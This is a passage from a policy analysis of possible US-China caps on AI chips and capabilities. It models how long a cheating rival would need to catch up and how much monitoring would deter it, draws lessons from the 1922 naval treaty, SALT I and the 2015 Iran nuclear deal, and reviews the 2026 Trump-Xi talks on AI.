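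Negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections for their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles only after they dropped a proposal for access "anytime, anywhere". The narrower plan included a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the designs of other missiles. The neutral data center applies the same idea to computing. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centers away from advanced military equipment now, so that inspectors could visit them later.

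### How long a cheater would need

Suppose both countries pause, the leader keeps to the agreement, and the follower secretly resumes. Gan calculates how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen capability. The follower progresses in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction d of whatever gap remains. If the gap at the start is G, diffusion contributes dG in the first month. The ratio between the two sources of progress is u = dG/a, and the time to catch up is

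T* = ln(1 + u) / d.

The logarithm appears because diffusion weakens as the follower has less left to copy. Suppose the gap is 100 points, d is 13.2% a month and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. At first the follower gains 13.2 + 3.4 = 16.6 points a month. At that rate it would close the gap in six months, which is why it counts as six months behind. But after six months it still has 31 points to go and is gaining only 7.5 points a month, so it draws level after 12 months. The formula gives the same answer, since u is 3.9 and ln(4.9)/0.132 is 12.

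A six-month lead can give the leader 12 months to react. The extra time depends on how heavily the follower relies on copying. With u at 3.9, diffusion provides 80% of the follower's initial progress and the catch-up time is twice the lead. If the follower did all its own research at a constant speed, a six-month lead would give the leader only six months.

For the pause to be safe, detecting a breach and acting on it must together take less time than the follower needs to catch up. A total of ten months would be soon enough if the follower needed twelve, but too late if it needed eight.

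### How much monitoring is enough

In Gan's game, a country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a breakout and 1.0 from a race. If a country caught cheating in time ends up in a race, cheating stops being the better choice once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If monitoring would produce m discoveries a month on average, the chance of at least one discovery within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance is at least 32% when m is at least 0.383/w.

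With a 12-month window, preventing cheating requires m to be about 0.032 discoveries a month, so a breach would go unnoticed for 31 months on average. If the window is half as long, m must be twice as high. In the baseline, a country gains 1.5 from cooperation and loses 27 for each unit of m, so it will accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that limit, the shortest workable window is 6.9 months. With a shorter window, the losses from enough monitoring to prevent cheating would exceed the gain from cooperation.

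A 32% chance of discovery may deter a calculating government, but it would do little to reassure a frightened rival that wants to know cheating would fail. The game shows only when cheating stops being profitable on average. If the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. A leader that insisted on reducing this to 10% would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay.

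### Chips added during a pause

The response window also shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips that a later breakout could use. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It drops below the critical 6.9 months at month 18.9, when the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs.

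How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the inputs. If compute doubles every three months, it ends at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones the end to month 31.8, while doubling the cost makes agreement impossible even at the start. If the follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. All these dates come well before the end of the five-year pause in Plan A.

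A limit on how countries use their chips becomes weaker if their stocks continue to grow. If the United States and China capped both use and stocks, the follower could not speed up a future breakout by accumulating hardware, so growing stocks would no longer shorten the time to catch a breach and respond. Both countries could keep the chips they have, but they would give up the economic benefits of adding more. If they were unwilling to do that, they could tighten the inspection schedule every few months, since a requirement to detect cheating within ten months, for instance, would be adequate on the first day but too slow a year later.

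The country that complies also needs time to react. In Gan's baseline, it can restart its research as soon as it discovers a breach. If restarting takes one month, the agreement lasts until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. This is a drawback of caps that are hard to reverse. Dismantling chips slows a breakout, but it could also leave the compliant country unable to respond to one for months.

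### What happens when the lead narrows

A cap that lets the follower have more chips shortens the window from the first day. Gan tests this by making the follower do more of its own research and copy less, while keeping it six months behind. In the table, the follower's research strength is the share of the leader's compute that would produce the same results. The last column shows how far into a pause the agreement remains worthwhile.

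| Follower's research strength | Window at the start (months) | Window after one year | Window after two years | Agreement lasts until month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (baseline) | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| 7% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 18% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | never workable |
| 100% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | never workable |

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. To deter it from breaching the agreement, monitoring would have to be about 2.7 times as intensive, so that a breach would be discovered in less than 12 months on average rather than 31. Neither country would pay for that at the baseline cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but by the same formulas it would last only about five months.

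China's chip stock is about 11% of America's. If Chinese researchers get as much from each chip as Americans do, China would fall between the second and third rows of this table, where a pause lasts between 2.5 and eight months. The 18.9-month baseline is for a weaker follower that depends much more on copying.

A lead in capability can make up for a smaller lead in chips. If the follower copies nothing, the agreement is workable at the start only when the leader is at least 4.9 months ahead of a rival with a quarter of its compute. The required lead rises to 7.3 months if the rival has half the leader's compute, and to 11.6 months if it has the same amount. So the equal ceiling on chips in the earlier example would require the leader to keep a much larger lead in its models, or both countries to accept much closer inspection.

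The calculation has to change when two countries are equal in both chips and capability. Either would pull ahead as soon as it cheated, so what matters is how large a lead it would need before the other could no longer recover. Let D be the number of months of full-speed progress that would make a lead decisive. At month t of the pause, the response window is

w = (1/g) × ln[1 + (e^(gD) − 1) × e^(−gt)],

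where g, the monthly growth in research capacity, is about 0.058. If D is 12 months, then after two years the window is ln(1.25)/0.058, or 3.9 months.

| Lead that would be decisive between equals | Window at the start (months) | Window after two years | Agreement lasts until month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 | 1.7 | never workable |
| 9 months | 9.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
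| 18 months | 18.0 | 6.5 | 22.8 |

Equality is therefore not always less stable. If a country needed an 18-month lead to defeat its rival, an agreement between equals would outlast the baseline agreement between a leader and a follower. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. If James Fearon is right that AI would not let a state escape nuclear retaliation, D is probably very large, or no lead would be enough. Someone who expects AI to break into every military network within weeks would choose a small D.

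### Weak points in the calculation

Gan's invented payoffs and the monitoring cost determine the 6.9-month critical window, so the dates in the tables are only illustrations. The direction of the results is more reliable, because a follower with more research capacity, or one that starts later with more chips, catches up faster whatever the payoffs are.

The baseline also simply assumes that, throughout the pause, the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. But the leader's chip stock is growing too, so this window should also shrink. If a leader's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. This window matters more for a cap meant to reassure the follower, but the model's assumption about it has the least support.

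Even with enough monitoring to make cooperation possible, racing remains a second equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, so two governments could sign a workable agreement and still abandon it because each expected the other to. Both governments also need a reason besides monitoring to expect the other to comply.

Gan's model may also make a breakout look easier than it would be. In the model, the follower can use its full research capacity in secret, even though inspectors would be in most of its data centers. A hidden program would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. If these were 1.5% of the follower's stock and research speed grew with the square root of compute, the follower's own research would run at about an eighth of its normal speed. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of about 26 months instead of 12, as long as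 the hidden researchers could still copy from the leader. The much shorter windows apply mainly to a government that suddenly takes back its declared chips, which inspectors would notice almost at once.

Another simplification is to count catching up as winning. In the baseline, a follower that cheated from the first day and met no response during the 36-month pause would overtake the frozen leader. But the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses every human scientist, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. The follower's breakout would matter only if it could do something decisive while temporarily ahead.

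Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the secrets it may expose. Coe and Vaynman concentrate on what inspections reveal and leave out the budget for inspectors, which they consider negligible next to the costs of arming and conflict. Since doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to prevent an agreement in Gan's baseline, even a moderate loss of security from exposed secrets could do the same. This would affect near-equal countries most, because they need the most monitoring.

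### Does a narrower lead make a first strike less likely?

The case for narrowing the lead is that it gives the follower less reason to attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state may strike first or build up its own arms because it expects the other side's arming to shift the balance of power against it. A follower that sees the leader pulling ahead has this motive. A cap that stops the lead from growing removes much of that motive, and a cap that shrinks the lead also leaves the follower with less to fear if the agreement later fails.

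Gan's game has a similar effect, since a follower with a bigger share of control is less tempted to cheat. The agreement lasts until month 10.8 if the leader would hold 55% of control in a race, and until month 25.7 if it would hold only 45%. These figures assume the follower's research strength stays at the baseline, but a real cap would probably change both its research strength and its share of control.

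Some combinations of rows show how the two effects might offset each other. If the leader starts with 60% of control and the follower has the baseline research strength of 1.7%, the agreement lasts 2.9 months. A cap that made the shares equal would extend the agreement to eight months if it raised the follower's research strength to 7%, but would shorten it to 2.5 months if it raised that strength to 18%. The model doesn't specify how much research strength goes with a given share of control, so it can't determine the best size for the lead. But it gives a reason to expect that a moderate reduction in the lead could make an agreement more stable, while a larger one could undo the benefit unless monitoring improved.

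The reduction can also alarm the leader. A leader that expects its advantage to disappear on a fixed date has the same motive to act early that the follower had before, whether by leaving the agreement or by attacking. Better monitoring would ease that fear, but the sensors and the neutral data center have to be working before the leader transfers chips. Otherwise, the leader would have less time to respond to a breach when it was least able to detect one.

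## What did earlier limits on ships, missiles and centrifuges do?

No government has yet operated under an AI cap, so the closest evidence comes from limits on older weapons. Negotiators capped battleships in 1922, missile launchers in 1972 and Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges in 2015. Each time they counted physical objects and had to decide how to handle improvements that didn't change the count.

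### Battleships

In 1921 Britain had the world's strongest navy, but the United States had the money to overtake it. Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, and Japan planned eight battleships and eight battlecruisers in response. At a conference in Washington that November, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations by proposing that everyone stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap ships he listed by name. The table gives the main limits in tons, from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

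| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Long-run ceiling for capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Ceiling for aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Ceiling for cruisers | none | none | none |

The long-run ceilings set a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships each. Britain began with 16% more tonnage than the United States. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years, so the British and American fleets would become equal only as new ships replaced old ones in the 1930s.

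The naval historian John Maurer explains the American offer in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The United States could afford a naval race better than its rivals, and President Warren Harding wanted the ships. But the public wanted lower spending, and Congress pushed Harding into calling the conference. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept. If they refused, Harding could blame them and ask Congress for the ships again. The United States mostly gave up a future lead that it could afford but Congress might never have funded.

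Britain gave up an existing lead. Its economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and ministers feared that the American program would leave them behind unless they spent enormous sums. Parity was better than what they expected from a race. A state that leads in AI but expects its rival to catch up is more like Britain than America.

Japan was under even more financial pressure. Its naval budget had risen from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all national spending. Its naval planners wanted a fleet at least 70% as strong as the American one, but the Americans insisted on 60%. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, accepted 60%, and in exchange the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables, so Hughes had a good idea of what Tokyo would accept.

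The limit on bases helped Japan a great deal because, without improved bases in Guam and the Philippines, an American fleet would arrive in Japanese waters weaker and far from its supplies. Maurer concludes that Japan's smaller navy left the conference dominant in the western Pacific. Hughes saw little loss in agreeing to the limit because he thought Congress would never pay for the bases in peacetime, and Maurer thinks he was right.

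A leader in AI might likewise persuade its rival to accept fewer chips by limiting how it uses its own chips. The obvious choice would be to limit military uses. But rules on AI weapons would be hard to verify, unlike limits on new docks and coastal guns, which are hard to hide.

The treaty limited each cruiser, the next largest type of surface warship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a navy could build. According to Roger Dingman's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, American admirals then asked for cruisers of the maximum size, Britain insisted on keeping 70 cruisers, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 ended without an agreement. A cap on the size of each training run would similarly leave a laboratory's total computing unlimited if the laboratory could do as many runs as it liked.

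The powers finally set totals for smaller warships at London in 1930. Japan's Cabinet had resolved to demand 70% of American levels in both heavy cruisers and smaller warships as a whole, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. It got almost 70% overall but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. To make this easier to accept, the United States agreed not to finish the last of its heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan would have 72% of American strength in them in 1935 and fall below 70% only later. Even so, Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. A gunman shot him soon afterward, and the treaty's opponents gradually took influence in the navy from its supporters.

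The treaty also steered navies toward aircraft carriers. A history by the U.S. Navy notes that in 1922 navies had already used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances. The treaty did not limit aircraft. In December 1941, Japanese planes sank battleships at Pearl Harbor, the type of ship that negotiators had counted most carefully. The negotiators had expected technology to change, so the treaty required the United States to call a conference after eight years to consider such changes. But the conference could change the limits only if every power agreed.

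### Japan's demand for equality

On December 29, 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan's policy was "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan wanted a "common upper limit" for all three powers, and the ambassador said it would scrap half its navy if the others accepted one, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*. The American negotiator Norman Davis (1936) told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that a common limit would change the 5-5-3 ratio to either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5.

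The Americans replied that equal fleets would make Japan stronger. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, distinguished equality of security from equality of armament. Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, argued that a navy's needs also depend on distance, coastlines and overseas possessions. The United States had to defend two oceans, while Japan could keep its whole fleet near home, so equal numbers would give Japan far more than it needed for defense. Davis proposed cutting all the fleets by the same proportion instead, which would have preserved the ratio that Japan objected to.

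Britain tried to satisfy Japanese pride without changing the naval balance. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Britain suggested a treaty whose preamble would recognize the equal sovereign rights of all the powers, while building programs stayed at about their existing levels. The proposal failed. Japan's delegates walked out of the next London conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

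Dingman points out that by then negotiators were treating navies as measures of national status as well as safety. In 1921 governments believed that cutting naval budgets would help their economies recover, but by the mid-1930s many believed that spending more would, and President Franklin Roosevelt was building warships partly for that reason. A ratio cap on chips could run into the same trouble. China might accept the smaller share while it was short of chips, then resent the cap once it could make its own.

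### Missile launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972, together known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against those missiles. The table combines figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) and the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

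| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total of the two | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most launchers allowed on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet Union began with 38% more launchers. Either side could add submarine launchers only by retiring older launchers. For instance, the United States could go from 656 to 710 submarine launchers by giving up 54 old land-based ones (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

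Washington accepted the lower numbers mainly because the Soviet Union was building and the United States was not. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which makes the American case for the agreement, put Soviet production at eight or nine submarines a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines with more than 1,000 missiles within five years. The next American submarine missile system could not have been ready before 1978 or 1979, so a five-year freeze stopped only a Soviet program. *BriefNotes* also acknowledged that Moscow might not have planned to exceed its existing number of land-based missiles.

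The Interim Agreement counted launchers but not warheads, and it explicitly allowed both sides to modernize their missiles. The United States was ahead in fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. If every Soviet missile carried one warhead, the United States could have matched the Soviet Union with 2,366 warheads by putting just two on each submarine missile and one on each land-based missile. Counting launchers missed this kind of growth, much as counting FLOP misses better algorithms.

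Launchers were convenient to count because satellites could photograph silos and submarines, and both sides promised not to interfere with this observation. Satellites couldn't see how many warheads were inside a missile. Counting those would have required much more intrusive checks, and the Americans had little reason to insist on them while they were ahead in MIRVs. But the Soviet Union soon developed its own MIRVs, and it had larger missiles to put them on.

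The negotiators had tried to stop missiles from getting larger but had not agreed on what counted as a "heavy" one. The United States announced its own definition, which Moscow did not accept. The two sides did agree that silo dimensions should not increase by more than 10% to 15%. If that limit applied to both width and depth, a silo's volume could still grow by about half.

The Soviet Union did not think it had won a better deal. Its negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said its higher submarine numbers only partly made up for American submarine bases abroad and the submarines of America's allies. By his count, the United States and its NATO allies could have 800 submarine launchers between them. The United States rejected this argument from geography, though it had used one itself in 1936 to explain why Japan should have the smaller navy.

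### Missile defenses and the Jackson Amendment

According to *SALT Treaties*, the ABM Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 launchers each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The limits were equal and had no expiry date. They addressed the fear of dominance more directly than the launcher freeze did. A state with good missile defenses might launch a first strike and hope to shoot down the missiles the other side had left. By limiting its defenses, each side left itself open to retaliation, which gave the other less reason to fear a first strike. Plan A's mutual threat against data centers is based on a similar idea.

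The treaty also shows that a cap can outlast the conditions its signers attached to it. American negotiators warned in 1972 that the United States could have reason to withdraw if the two sides did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. None came into force in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty until June 2002, when it withdrew on its own.

Many members of Congress disliked the launcher numbers, even though the United States led in warheads. Senator Henry Jackson attached an amendment to the resolution that approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972. It called on the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 on equal ceilings, including one for missiles with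 MIRVs. These ceilings became the basis of the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never approved.

Jackson's demand resembles Japan's in 1934, although the United States was ahead in important ways. Legislators can easily compare two numbers in a treaty, but it takes a long explanation to show why the smaller number is enough. Any asymmetric cap on AI would have this problem. An American president who accepted a lower training limit than China's in exchange for keeping more chips would have to explain the lower limit to Congress, and Chinese leaders would have similar trouble defending a 5 to 3 American advantage in chips.

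### Centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was an agreement between Iran and six stronger powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The six powers imposed a cap on Iran's nuclear program and offered relief from economic sanctions in return, but accepted no limits on their own programs. The deal is therefore a poor guide to why a leader would restrain itself. However, it dealt with improving technology far better than the naval treaty or the launcher freeze had.

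A centrifuge spins uranium gas to increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can make fuel for power plants or, if they keep spinning the gas, material for a bomb. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one weapon. This period, known as breakout time, was how long the other powers would have to respond.

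| What the deal limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development on enrichment | Specified activities only | 8 years |
| Enrichment capacity at Natanz, the main site | 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Production of key centrifuge parts | Continuous surveillance | 20 years |

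The United States Institute of Peace's *The Final Deal*, the published text of the agreement, contains the research limits and the centrifuge cap. The periods ran from the day the deal took effect unless the text gave another starting point, according to the European External Action Service's *Annex I*.

The IR-1 is an old, inefficient centrifuge. Iran's IR-2m and IR-4 machines could enrich uranium roughly three to five times as fast. If the deal had allowed 5,060 centrifuges of any kind, Iran could have multiplied its capacity by replacing the old machines, without exceeding the limit. Assuming breakout time shrank in proportion, it might then have fallen from 12 months to between 2.4 and four months.

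The negotiators closed this gap by limiting the type of centrifuge as well as the number. They kept newer models out of production and restricted research to improve them. A comparable AI agreement would cap compute in H100-equivalents and restrict work on better algorithms.

Iran got rid of 98% of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The removed centrifuges went into storage under international monitoring, so Iran stopped using them but didn't lose them permanently.

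The research limits were also the first to expire. By the eighth year Iran could start building and stockpiling its advanced IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the initial limits ended. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) recounts that Iran's plan for expanding its program in years nine to 13 was not public until the Associated Press obtained it in 2016. An AI agreement with the same schedule would let both countries develop better algorithms to use as soon as the compute cap ended. Keeping the research limits for longer than the cap would be safer.

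The deal broke down before that schedule could matter. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019 and later installed many advanced centrifuges. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites.

Under the nuclear deal, Iran shipped out its uranium and dismantled its centrifuges, which took time to reverse, while an American president could restore sanctions with an order. China could conclude that a US cap on AI would not be enough if a later president could drop it as easily, and want a concession that the United States could not take back.

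### Is there a naval tonnage for AI?

In May 2026, before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argued that the two countries should talk about AI but not sign an agreement. It objected that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are nearly impossible to count in a way that reflects what the model can do. It added that a research program that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

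Proposals for AI caps usually count chips or FLOP. Chips are fairly similar to tonnage as a measure, since investigators can trace most of them to their owners. Countries measured tonnage differently, so the 1922 treaty had to define it as the weight of a ship fully crewed and equipped for war, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Tonnage did not measure the quality of a ship's guns or crew, just as a chip count does not measure the quality of the algorithms. It was good enough for a treaty because all sides could check it and it was somewhat related to fighting power.

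R Street's objection is much stronger against limits on research. Its second example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. The convention had no inspection system, and legitimate work on diseases can look much like work on weapons. A ban on better algorithms would face similar difficulties. The Iran deal did limit research, but centrifuge research, unlike work on algorithms, needs special machines in known buildings, which inspectors can visit.

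R Street also argues that the naval treaty favored the country that left it, Japan, because the others had built their fleets around limits it no longer obeyed. Historians disagree. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenseless. But if Maurer is right about Congress, the United States would probably not have fortified them anyway.

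Dingman's account is less favorable to Japan, which left the treaty but, in his view, prepared for the war less well than the United States did. The limits forced American admirals to rethink how to cross the Pacific without bases, and they developed better carriers and submarines. Japan's admirals fixated on fleet ratios and a single decisive battle, spent heavily on the giant *Yamato*-class battleships and neglected defenses against submarines.

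A cap on AI chips would require a larger sacrifice than the limits on battleships did, and this difference matters more than the choice of unit. Battleships earned no money, so governments that stopped building them could cut spending during a recession, whereas a government that capped AI chips would give up income. The United States also gave up little when it froze launchers in 1972, because it had no immediate plans to build more. Neither case shows a leader giving up something as valuable as a large share of its AI chips.

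Battleships also took years to build. Under the 1922 treaty, a country could begin building a replacement three years before it was due to enter service, and had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty. The other powers could therefore expect about five years between Japan's announcement and its first new battleship, if Japan kept to the limits until they expired. By contrast, a government that took back its AI chips from inspectors could start a forbidden training run the same day.

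## Have Washington and Beijing shown any willingness to accept caps?

Neither government has agreed to cap its own AI. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026, and the results they announced concern further talks, warnings about AI accidents and human control of military decisions. None of these limits compute or capability. AI executives, their employees and the British government have asked for more, but their requests are not binding.

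### What the presidents announced

Trump and Xi first met in Beijing from May 13 to 15. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a broad phrase Xi has kept using. On AI, the meeting mainly opened the way to talks. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited it with creating a more pragmatic framework for AI dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum hosted at Stanford University, were unsure how useful the new channels would be.

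Officials held the first AI talks in New York on September 20, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the talks were held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave AI one sentence with no details. Bessent gave more detail, telling journalists that Washington had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

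The presidents took up the idea later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two results on AI: a dialogue about its risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House as saying that the two leaders preferred the term "super intelligence". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

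Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A working channel would reduce that danger, which matters to two states that might sabotage each other's data centers. But it would reveal little about how far the other side's research had advanced.

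On November 10 Bessent described a wider agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is probably the closest the talks have come to discussing a capability cap, because a joint cap would need tests that both governments accepted. However, they can compare testing methods without revealing results or setting a cap. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. EconoTimes observed that China's public summary did not mention testing.

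The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. It says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

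Even a detailed version of this rule would restrict who can give an order without limiting what AI can do. It would help with the fear of losing control, since an AI system could not start a war by itself, but it would do little about the fear of dominance. A commander could approve an operation planned entirely by AI, and the country with more chips could still run more AI planners. Inspectors would also struggle to check whether a human had really made the decision.

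### Washington's fear of falling behind

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up. On September 13 he said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Bessent voiced the same fear in June, when he called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026).

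Washington also fears its rival's dominance. Bessent regards the American lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and a cap that reassured Beijing by shrinking that lead would weaken the defense.

Trump's statements in November were less consistent. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). That condition would rule out most caps on the United States alone but could allow a joint one. In Shenzhen, however, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Even a bilateral cap, which falls short of a global rule, would be far more restrictive than anything he has endorsed. Bessent left slightly more room for a cap in his November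 10 speech, saying that the need to manage new areas of risk would grow as the technology advanced.

Washington has continued to limit China's compute. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under license. On November 16, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the compute available to China is abroad, so cutting off most of that compute would considerably widen the American lead in chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

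Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to China's effort to build its own chips. He thinks those chips are probably many years behind. If he is right about why demand is weak, an American offer to sell more chips in exchange for a cap may be worth less to Beijing than the chip gap suggests.

In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Two other proposals would let the government block dangerous models, but the SAFE AI Act's power to limit the speed of progress comes closest to a capability cap.

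On its own, the draft would cap only the leader, because it would restrain American developers and require nothing of China. It could still help a later agreement. Friedman objected to Plan A partly because a president cannot simply order private laboratories to comply, and this law would supply some of that authority. But most of its measures would not start until 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. By then, algorithms would be about five times as efficient if their efficiency tripled every year.

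### Beijing wants safety talks but rejects a slowdown

Chinese officials have endorsed talks on AI safety while objecting to American calls for slower development. On September 14, after the heads of several American AI companies had urged a slowdown, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) also quotes him calling instead for "open and inclusive development" of AI for everyone. His argument concerns a right to develop as well as safety, and it would be hard to reconcile with a freeze that left China behind.

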